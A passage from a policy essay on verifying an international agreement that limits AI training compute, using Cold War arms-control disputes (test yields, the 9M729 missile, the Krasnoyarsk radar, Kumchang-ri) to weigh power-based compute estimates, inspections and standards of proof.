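A hostile state could also create a violation on a rival's territory. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a front company could rent the 694,000 chip-hours needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP for about $2.1 million. If states were strictly responsible for computing done on their territory, the rival would be in breach even if it didn't know about the customer.

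The best rule is probably to make the host state responsible for ending every violation, whoever committed it, but to reserve sanctions for states that directed, tolerated or negligently missed one. The host state would have to stop the run, give inspectors the logs and hand over the weights. The other parties could then deal with the danger before settling who was to blame. A government that discovered and reported a violation itself, and took these steps promptly, would face no penalty.

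The deadline would have to be short because, at the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 H100s can finish a forbidden run in about a week. A government that took two weeks to answer might find only a finished model. By then someone might have copied the weights to another country, where the host's police couldn't recover them.

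## Past disputes over missile range, test yields and the purpose of buildings

Many accusations under an AI agreement would depend on a number, such as how much compute a training run used, or on a purpose, such as what a data centre is for. Governments have argued about both before. The United States accused Moscow of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed yield and of building a missile that could fly farther than agreed. It also disputed the purpose of a Soviet radar and of some tunnels in North Korea.

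Better instruments can help settle a dispute over a number, such as a missile's range or a test's yield, but they may not help at all when the dispute is over what a building is for, because the two sides may already agree on every measurement of it.

### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that large. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the dispute was over how to work out its yield, the energy it released.

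Analysts first calculated a magnitude, M, from the strength of the seismic waves. They then found the yield in kilotons, q, from a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

The United States took A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. But hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion therefore produced stronger waves than an American one of the same size, and without the right bias correction, American estimates of Soviet yields were too high.

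American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The limit took effect in 1976, and US Air Force analysts soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but it chose one about half as large as the data suggested because it didn't want to underestimate Soviet tests. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so making half the correction reduces the error factor only to its square root. If the error in Kazakhstan had been the same as in Alaska, a factor of 3.75, the panel's correction would have left a factor of about 1.9, and a legal 100-kiloton test would have looked like 190 kilotons.

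From 1981 until 1990, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and seismologists objected. The paper *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) confirmed a large difference between the test sites, and Evernden and Marsh, in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), blamed incorrect claims of cheating on the neglect of geology. Even with the best estimate of the correction for geology, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine say that random error could account for all of them.

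Officials also misdescribed the random error. They rated the method as accurate to within a factor of two, so that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and a cheat couldn't choose the direction of the error. The error was a bigger worry for an honest state, because if it tested at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests would look like violations.

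Analysts could have reduced the random error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If Z methods have independent errors, each with an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z),

so three methods with a factor of 2 give a factor of about 1.5. But more readings of the same kind of wave wouldn't have corrected the error from geology. For that, the analysts needed Soviet explosions of known size.

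In 1988, the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests, and the two countries carried out a joint experiment with an explosion on each side's territory. Reagan had insisted on an American technique called CORRTEX, in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. US officials said the true yield was clearly below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons.

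In 1990, the Bush administration softened the accusation, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

### The Russian missile with a disputed range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with a maximum range of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014, the United States declared that Russia had broken it with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 km.

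*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia allegedly hid its violation of the treaty. The treaty let a country test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

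The accusation holds only if the missile was the same both times, and Russia was developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this complication helps explain why the Obama administration hadn't released conclusive evidence.

The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the missile tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launch vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The United States didn't publish the full flight data, which might have revealed how it tracked the missile. Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the tests. That may have been Russia's motive, but an innocent country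 would also have asked for the evidence.

Coats says that Russia acknowledged the 9M729 missile only after the United States published its name, and even then denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland that Russia said broke the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the two countries never measured the missile's range together.

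A test flight sets only a lower limit on a missile's maximum range. A single flight of 1,200 km would disprove Russia's figure of 480 km, but no number of 480 km flights could confirm it, since the missile might have carried less than a full load of fuel. In October 2025, Ukraine said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at it 23 times since August and that the missile had struck targets more than 1,200 km away. If so, Russia's figure was false, but the treaty had ended six years earlier.

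### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. A powerful radar deep inside a country could help direct such a defence, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. This rule did not apply to radars for tracking satellites.

In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It looked like the Soviet Union's early-warning radars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. But it stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the newspaper's *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites.

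Nobody disputed where the radar stood or which way it faced, but the Soviet explanation was hard to disprove because a large radar of this type can serve several purposes. In a report to Congress published by the Reagan Library (1985), the US government based its finding of a violation on the radar's "siting, orientation and capability".

In September 1987, three members of Congress and their advisers spent four hours at the site and took about 1,000 photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that they found shoddy construction, no protection against a nuclear blast, and at least two more years of work to do. They concluded that the radar didn't violate the treaty "at this time". Their evidence suggested that the radar would make a poor control centre for missile defence. But an early-warning radar in that place was illegal even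 without blast protection, and the State Department didn't change its position.

At least one Soviet official already agreed with the Americans. In a note of 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland, to cover missiles coming from the north-east. The Soviet government still said publicly that the radar was for tracking satellites. In a memo of November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, also published by the university, six senior officials considered what to offer in return for an end to the dispute. They pointed to American radars in Greenland and Britain, which the American government said were only modernised versions of older ones, and suggested mothballing the radars on both sides.

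The Americans insisted on demolition. On 23 October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", and the government agreed to dismantle it. Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. But he had signed the 1987 memo, almost a year after Katayev's note, so the leadership may have known more than he implied.

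The United States was right about the violation but may have been wrong about the motive. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet experts who say the defence ministry chose the site mainly to save money, since a legal site in the far north had a harsh climate and no infrastructure. The radar filled a gap in early warning, and this account doesn't support American fears that it was for a nationwide missile defence.

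### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea promised not to build new graphite-moderated reactors, a type suited to making plutonium, or related facilities. By late 1998, some American officials suspected it was building such a reactor underground at Kumchang-ri. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists the main clues. Workers had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have supplied its cooling water. A South Korean opposition politician claimed the site would eventually produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

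North Korea said that the tunnels were for storing food, and at first demanded $300 million to let anyone inspect them. It agreed to a visit in March 1999. The United States offered help with growing potatoes and continued to send food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. According to NTI, the food that arrived after the visit was worth about $300 million.

In May, fourteen Americans spent three days measuring and filming the site in North Korea. The State Department's report, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), says that almost all the tunnels were bare rock and that there was no sign anyone had ever installed equipment. The shape and size were wrong for a reactor. However, the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* says the US government also found that the site could house a nuclear facility in future if North Korea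 made substantial changes. The State Department therefore cleared the site only "at present".

Sceptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment before the visit, because satellite images from that period showed extra vehicles and people. The State Department replied that construction hadn't reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would arrive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. A second team found the tunnels still empty and unfinished in May 2000.

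The visits ruled out a reactor at Kumchang-ri at that time, but the published findings don't include the purpose of the tunnels. The visits also couldn't rule out nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea, which bought technology from A. Q. Khan's network.

### Estimating compute from power and time

Few researchers have compared these disputes with the ones an AI agreement might cause. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) makes a broader comparison and is fairly optimistic. He finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, and argues that with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks states have already managed. But he measures success by whether a system detects violations, and the INF Treaty collapsed even though American intelligence had detected the 9M729 missile.

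The closest match for the argument over test yields is an argument over the size of a training run. A verifier that knows how much power the chips used, and for how long, can estimate the compute:

operations = power × time / energy per operation.

Estimating a rival's computation from its energy use requires knowing how much energy its chips use per operation, just as estimating a test's yield from seismic waves requires knowing the rock under the test site. If the verifier uses a figure measured on its own chips, its estimates may be wrong at all of the rival's sites.

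For example, suppose the chips in a Chinese data centre draw one megawatt for 30 days, using 2.6 × 10¹² joules. An H100 that draws 700 watts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second uses 1.75 picojoules per operation. American analysts who assumed the Chinese chips were equally efficient would estimate 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. If the chips actually used twice as much energy per operation, the true total would be 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft allows if approval is given.

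The two countries could prevent this mistake with their own version of the 1988 experiment. Each would run a training job of known size on its own chips while the other measured the power it used. They could also copy the test ban's "whoops" clause, which allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Without such a clause, a run that accidentally went 2 per cent over the limit could become a diplomatic crisis.

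Calibration would be less reliable for chips than for explosions, though. The geology of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan was fixed, but an operator can switch number formats in an afternoon, which can greatly change the energy a chip uses per operation. The verifier would have to calibrate for each format and also know which one the operator had used.

The verifier of an AI agreement may also have no measurements to reanalyze. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union recorded every large nuclear test, so analysts could recalculate the yields years later with a better formula. If a training run took place where nobody had installed a meter, there would be no readings to recalculate.

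### What a cluster could do and what its owner says it does

The INF Treaty limited what a missile was capable of, whatever its owner planned to do with it. The MIRI draft's 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters likewise applies even if the owner's purpose is harmless. In both cases, an owner can answer an accusation by pointing to how it has used the equipment so far.

A company with 4,000 linked H100s might say it uses them only for inference. Its logs might be completely accurate, but like Russia's short flights, they would show only a minimum for what the equipment can do. The same chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

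A state could also combine legal steps, as Russia allegedly did with its two launchers. Its engineers could perfect their training software during an approved run at a monitored site. Elsewhere, a company could build an inference centre with the same chips and fast network. Neither project would break a limit on training runs, but together they would leave the state ready to start a forbidden run at short notice.

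A cluster's capability is easier to check than a missile's. An inspector can count the chips, look up their speed and calculate the most computation they could do, without a demonstration. If inspectors from both sides could count the chips together, the accuser would not need to reveal secret tracking data.

The bigger problem is that a rule based on capability would forbid too much. The United States and the Soviet Union could do without ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but almost any large commercial data centre could carry out a forbidden training run, so the rule would ban nearly all of them. The rule is practical for clusters that nobody monitors. For monitored clusters, the verifier has to find out how the operator uses the chips.

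### A data centre said to serve civilians

In a dispute over use, the accused state might say that a data centre serves shops and hospitals. The Soviet Union made a similar claim about its radar, giving a plausible civilian purpose for a machine that could also be used for a forbidden one. The claim about the data centre could even be true, but a genuine list of customers wouldn't rule out a violation, because the same centre could serve hospitals by day and train a secret model at night.

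The United States could make a strong case about the Krasnoyarsk radar without reading Soviet plans because the treaty judged early-warning radars by their position and direction, which were visible to satellites. An AI agreement could also rely on visible features instead of purpose. It could require large training runs to take place in separate buildings and allow only slow connections between machines everywhere else. An inspector who found fast connections in an inference centre would then have proof of a violation, whatever the owner said they were for.

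But such a rule would be harder to check and would burden honest operators more. A satellite can't detect network cables, and technicians can replace them between inspections, whereas nobody could turn a building-sized radar antenna to face the other way. Some honest operators need fast connections because a very large model may have to run on many chips at once.

The radar was also a much less urgent problem than a data centre would be. The Soviet Union never finished it, so the two governments could argue for six years without it going into operation. A data centre may already be running when the dispute begins, and if the accuser wins, it can hardly demand the demolition of a building that hospitals depend on.

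### A suspected secret site

An unexplained building with a large power supply and cooling equipment would be the closest AI equivalent of Kumchang-ri. In both cases, the signs from outside are ambiguous and a visit can answer the main question. If inspectors find an empty shell that never had enough power for a cluster, the accusation is probably wrong.

However, finding an empty building would prove less in an AI dispute. Nobody can quickly remove a reactor without leaving traces, and the unfinished tunnels suggested that there had never been one to remove. Chips are much easier to move. At eight to a server, 4,000 H100s would fit in 500 servers, which a few trucks could carry. The Americans reached Kumchang-ri 65 days after North Korea agreed to the visit, which would have been long enough for those chips to finish about nine forbidden runs.

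Inspectors should therefore look for signs that equipment has been there, such as empty racks, marks on the floor and heavy-duty cooling pipes. Electricity bills would also show whether the building had ever used enough power to run it. But a former cryptocurrency mine could leave the same traces, and the owner might have generated its own electricity.

The parties should also agree on access before anyone suspects cheating. North Korea had no duty to admit the Americans to Kumchang-ri, so it could ask for money. If an AI agreement left access to be negotiated case by case, a state could profit from looking suspicious, and a state that really was hiding chips in a building could remove them during the negotiations.

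### Disputes without a close precedent

These cases have no close equivalent to a surprisingly good AI model. If a company matches a rival's model with a tenth of the compute, an accuser can point to that result but has no missile, explosion or building to examine. The nuclear rivals did get more out of permitted activity. Van der Vink and Paine note that better missile accuracy and better ways of predicting yields made large tests less important. But that progress didn't look like evidence of an illegal explosion, whereas a better AI model might look like evidence of an illegal training run.

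The test ban took almost two years to come into force, and both countries could test large warheads in the meantime. American tests in that period were two to seven times over the future limit, and the United States assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. If an AI agreement had a similar delay, companies could rush to train large models before it began. When one of those models appeared years later, its owner could say the training had been legal at the time. The verifier would need dated records to check this.

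The four cases are also of little help with theft. A state that steals a trained model can store it on a few drives and doesn't have to train anything, whereas a state that steals missile plans still has to build the missile. Distributed training only partly resembles the 9M729 case. Russia allegedly combined two kinds of legal test on one missile, and American intelligence could track that missile. With a distributed run, the verifier may have to connect dozens of rooms that each look legal before it knows there is a run to track.

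### Why some disputes ended

| Dispute | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test yields | 1976 | 1990 | Shared test data, a softer accusation and ratification |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | 1989 | A Soviet admission and demolition |
| Kumchang-ri | 1998 | 1999 | A visit |
| 9M729 missile | 2013 | Unsettled when the treaty ended in 2019 | American withdrawal |

The Kumchang-ri dispute was the quickest to settle because the question was narrow and people could answer it by looking at the site. Both governments also had reasons to want an answer, since Congress had threatened to stop paying for the 1994 deal, under which North Korea was receiving 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year.

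The main evidence about the Krasnoyarsk radar hardly changed in six years. Satellites had shown its position and direction from the start, and in February 1987 the US Senate voted 93 to 2 that it was a clear violation, according to a report published by the Reagan Library (1987). But over time the Soviet leadership came to want a new treaty on long-range weapons more. In a report from December 1988, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the US government said it couldn't conclude one until the radar was gone. Krepon thinks that Gorbachev gave up the radar because he wanted and needed that treaty. The visible evidence still mattered, because it left the Soviet government with a poor excuse and gave the Americans a clear demand to make.

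Politics also delayed the end of the dispute over test yields. The Air Force's panel accepted in 1977 that a correction was needed, but the accusations continued for another 13 years. Van der Vink and Paine blame officials who opposed a complete test ban and used the uncertainty to delay one. Both favoured such a ban themselves, but they quote a Defence Department official who wrote, soon after leaving the Reagan administration, that some of his colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues" because debating it would delay a ban. But the Americans also had a genuine technical reason for doubt before 1988, because they had no Soviet explosions of confirmed size to test their formula against.

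The 9M729 dispute had none of these advantages. The two sides had no shared measurement, the evidence came partly from secret sources, and a visit to look at the missile wouldn't have shown how far it could fly. The two governments may also have had little desire to save the treaty. Coats believed Russia wanted to be free of it. Krepon speculates that Russian generals wanted back what Gorbachev had given up, and says Trump was easily persuaded to leave. The treaty's rules had once been easier to enforce. In 1988, the US government reported that the Soviet violations it had raised under the treaty were resolved or being resolved.

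The parties to an AI agreement could prepare for some of these problems. They could calibrate their instruments on each other's chips, choose limits that inspectors can check by looking, and agree in advance on the right to visit. These steps are much easier before an accusation, when neither side knows whom the results will hurt. Once the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of cheating, even a proposal to put seismic stations on Soviet soil was disputed. Members of Congress suggested 12 stations in 1987, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept them, but the White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no data from the Soviet Union.

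## Who judges an unclear case, and by what standard

The United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how to check for nuclear tests on Soviet soil long before 1987. In February 1963, they were negotiating a ban on all tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors. The United States asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

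A seismologist could have estimated how much more likely seven visits were than three to catch a secret test. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Seven random visits would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it, and three would have a 3 per cent chance. If the seismologist could narrow the possibilities to ten tremors, the chances would rise to 70 and 30 per cent. But no instrument could show whether a 30 per cent chance of getting caught would deter the Soviet Union, or how much risk the United States should accept.

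### Adequate verification is a political judgement

The numbers came from bargaining. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, but the two sides had talked without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections.

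American officials didn't agree among themselves either. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby recalls the arguments from his time on the agency's staff. The CIA doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban. By April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that didn't let the United States go on testing below a detection threshold. More inspections would not have answered that objection, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing.

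Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that people use claims about verification to get the security policy they already want. Governments agree on how to verify a treaty when the important players want the treaty and think the checks won't be too burdensome. Opponents can make the real difficulties worse to block it. Her history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban wasn't a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily.

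Technical evidence still limits what people can reasonably claim. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. As Daley points out, opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was to dig the cavern and keep it secret. Better geology could have narrowed that disagreement, but it couldn't have settled how much of the remaining risk to accept.

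### Access that reassures one side can expose the other

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that domestic opposition stems from a problem with inspections. Inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help their own country in a war. The inspected state therefore refuses close inspections, and the other side's hawks can fairly say the remaining checks are too weak.

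In their model, a state that has promised not to arm will resist cheating in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a round that hasn't succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the other side can take away. G is the gain from succeeding instead of suffering the punishment, k is the cost of the work, and δ is a number just below 1 that makes later gains count for less.

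Suppose S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.5, and ignore δ. If each round has a 20 per cent chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least 37.5 per cent of failed rounds. If the chance is 30 per cent, monitoring has to catch 76 per cent. So the faster a state can cheat, the more it has to reveal to reassure its rival. But if it reveals too much, the rival would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If reassuring the rival requires revealing that much, no deal is possible.

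Iraq is their most troubling example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption to conclude that the programmes continued. Since Iraq was good at hiding things, the agencies weren't surprised to find little direct evidence.

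Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit battleships. Spies could count them reliably, so nobody had to admit inspectors.

The model's assumptions are too optimistic for an AI agreement. It assumes there are no false alarms, so an innocent state never looks guilty. It also assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a state succeeds in arming, but a state could keep a forbidden AI model secret for months.

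### Does the problem feed itself?

In August 2026, Daley argued that espionage and politics would reinforce each other in an AI agreement. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare all training runs above some size. His argument goes in a circle:

1. The inspected state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
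3. Domestic critics in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

Daley thinks AI speeds this up because the software that finds a hidden training run in the data can also find military secrets there. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement less likely.

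The first step is well supported. Iraq behaved this way, and so did Khrushchev, who said more than three inspections would amount to spying. The third step also has good precedents. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

The other two steps don't always hold. Having less data doesn't necessarily increase doubt if the missing data had nothing to do with compliance, and a sealed check that releases only "within the limit" or "over the limit" could in theory withhold everything else. A higher standard doesn't always require more access either, because the parties could instead change the limit to something easier to see.

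The test-ban talks are also evidence against a spiral. The American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven in under three years. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* linked this change to advances in detection. Better instruments seem to have led Washington to ask for fewer inspections, though not few enough for a deal.

Whether demands for access keep growing depends on how large a further demand each one provokes. If each new demand is half as large as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first, but if each is as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Daley doesn't estimate this ratio, and it would be hard to do so before negotiations began. His argument is a good reason to design monitoring that reveals little, but it doesn't show that an agreement would fail.

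Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. If one expected a short lead to become permanent, it would have little reason to join.

### Five ways to handle a doubtful case

**A consultative commission** brings the two sides together to talk. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their missile agreements, including situations that "may be considered ambiguous". Each side supplied information voluntarily, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

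By September 1979 the commission had held 15 sessions and written the procedures for dismantling surplus weapons. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the commission had "worked rather well", partly because of the secrecy. But after meeting Gorbachev in October 1986, President Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviet Union had neither corrected its violations nor explained them adequately, despite extensive exchanges in the commission.

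Neither man was neutral, since Buchheim ran half of the commission and Reagan was the accuser, but their accounts are consistent. The commission could clear up misunderstandings and agree on procedures as long as both governments wanted the treaties to work. It had no way to overrule a government that wouldn't admit a violation, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar. An AI commission could usefully decide whether the text a model writes during reinforcement learning counts towards its training total, preferably before anyone is accused.

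A challenge inspection lets one state demand a visit to a suspicious site in another. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can also ask the Executive Council to clarify an ambiguous situation. If this doesn't resolve the state's concern within 60 days, the state can call for a special session of all the members.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. An accuser may fear looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, an American-led coalition bombed sites it linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions whether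 one of the sites was a proper target. A right to inspect does little good if governments never use it, so an AI agreement might do better to schedule some short-notice visits at random, which would keep a visit from being an accusation.

An independent technical panel can assess the evidence for everyone. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban created one team to establish what had happened in Syria and another to identify who was responsible. In 2020, the second team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use.

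The team did not make the final judgment. According to Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021), the Executive Council, which is made up of governments, has the key role in determining compliance, and each state can also reach its own conclusion from its own sources.

An AI panel could still be valuable if it only published the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence and left each government to combine that with its own suspicions. Daley would have such a panel test possible ways of cheating against threats agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. It would keep sensitive methods secret but release its conclusions and their margins of error. This helps only if both sides trust the panel. According to a study of verification from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, states tend to use evidence to reinforce the attitudes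 they already have.

**Putting the burden of proof on the accused** means that a state must show it is complying once serious doubts arise. MIRI's team expects leaders who fear extinction to take this position, and to threaten to destroy a rival's AI infrastructure if the rival can't satisfy them. The rule would stop a cheating state from using missing records as a defense. It would also have condemned Iraq in 2003, though Iraq had no forbidden weapons left. The rule is much fairer when the agreement specifies which records would clear a state, so that an honest operator can keep them from the start.

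**A rule tied to visible features** leaves less to judge. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could monitor from a distance. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. But testing continued underground, and by August 1963, before the Senate had approved the treaty, American agencies were preparing larger underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise ban large unregistered clusters and leave research unrestricted, but better algorithms would then weaken it.

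The table shows how far each method could answer the five questions a verifier may face.

| Method | Detection | Classification | Interpretation | Explanation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative commission | No | If the accused shares data | Yes, if both sides agree | If the accused shares data | Only through an admission |
| Challenge inspection | At the site visited | Often | No | Sometimes, from records | Sometimes, from records and staff |
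| Technical panel | By checking sensor data | Yes, with an error rate | Advice only | Partly | Yes, if it has the mandate |
| Burden on the accused | No | If the records are complete | No | If the records are complete | Rarely |
| Visible features | Easier | Easier | Mostly settled in advance | Often unnecessary | No |

### Could inspectors verify a slowdown now?

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) say that the United States and China wouldn't need any new technology for a slowdown. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which each country would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. They could also direct AI agents to search this material for violations.

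This would help greatly with explaining what happened, which is what sensors do worst. If a company's model suddenly improved, inspectors could look up the experiments behind the improvement. They could also check rules that power meters can't check, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

The obvious objection to these inspections is espionage. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies leak so badly that a rival state can already steal most of their secrets. That may be true today, but a government that agreed to the inspections would also give up the chance to fix the leaks. Choussat and Khoja compare their plan to American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear warheads. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, but an inspector who reads a company's code learns how to build its models.

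The inspectors would also see only the companies where they were stationed. To find secret projects elsewhere, Choussat and Khoja would audit chipmakers' production and sales, then compare the total with the number of chips in declared projects. They say this would let the two countries count the chips "confidently". That is plausible for new chips but too optimistic for the millions sold before an agreement, which nobody has registered.

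MIRI's team also argues that large covert projects would be hard to hide and that unmonitored chips will gradually wear out. Restricting researchers could help too. One member of the team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. But the same person guesses that monitoring would miss 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 500,000 could reach 10²⁶ in six. The team may be right that this wouldn't support a serious attempt at superintelligence, but it would be enough to break the agreement many times.

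Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that with serious effort states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They would use purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. The paper is much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Its timetable seems more realistic than a claim that everything is ready now, because it doesn't require rivals to open all their files to each other. In a crisis, whole-lab inspection might fill the gap if both governments were frightened enough to accept the exposure.

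### Less proof for the first step

A verifier can respond to an unclear case in steps, without first deciding whether the state is guilty. It can ask the state a question, then inspect, then suspend the use of the chips under suspicion. Each step needs less proof than the one after it because a mistake at that step would do less harm.

Let p be the chance of a violation, B the harm that a step would prevent if the state is guilty, and F the harm it would do if the state is innocent. The step is worth taking if

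p × B > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + B).

The table uses invented costs and assumes that every step would prevent the same harm, B = 50.

| Step | Harm if the state is innocent (F) | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 2% |
| Inspect the site | 10 | 17% |
| Suspend the chips | 50 | 50% |
| Impose sanctions | 200 | 80% |

With these costs, the chip classifier's earlier flag, which raised the probability of cheating from one in 1,000 to 3 per cent, would justify a question. The power meter's alarm, which put the probability at 47 per cent, would justify an inspection. If the inspectors then found evidence 20 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest operator, the probability would rise to about 95 per cent, enough for sanctions.

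The formula also shows why governments with the same evidence could demand different standards of proof. If a leader believed that a forbidden run might kill everyone and set B at 10,000, a 2 per cent probability of cheating would be enough to justify sanctions. A leader who thought the danger was exaggerated would require a much higher probability.

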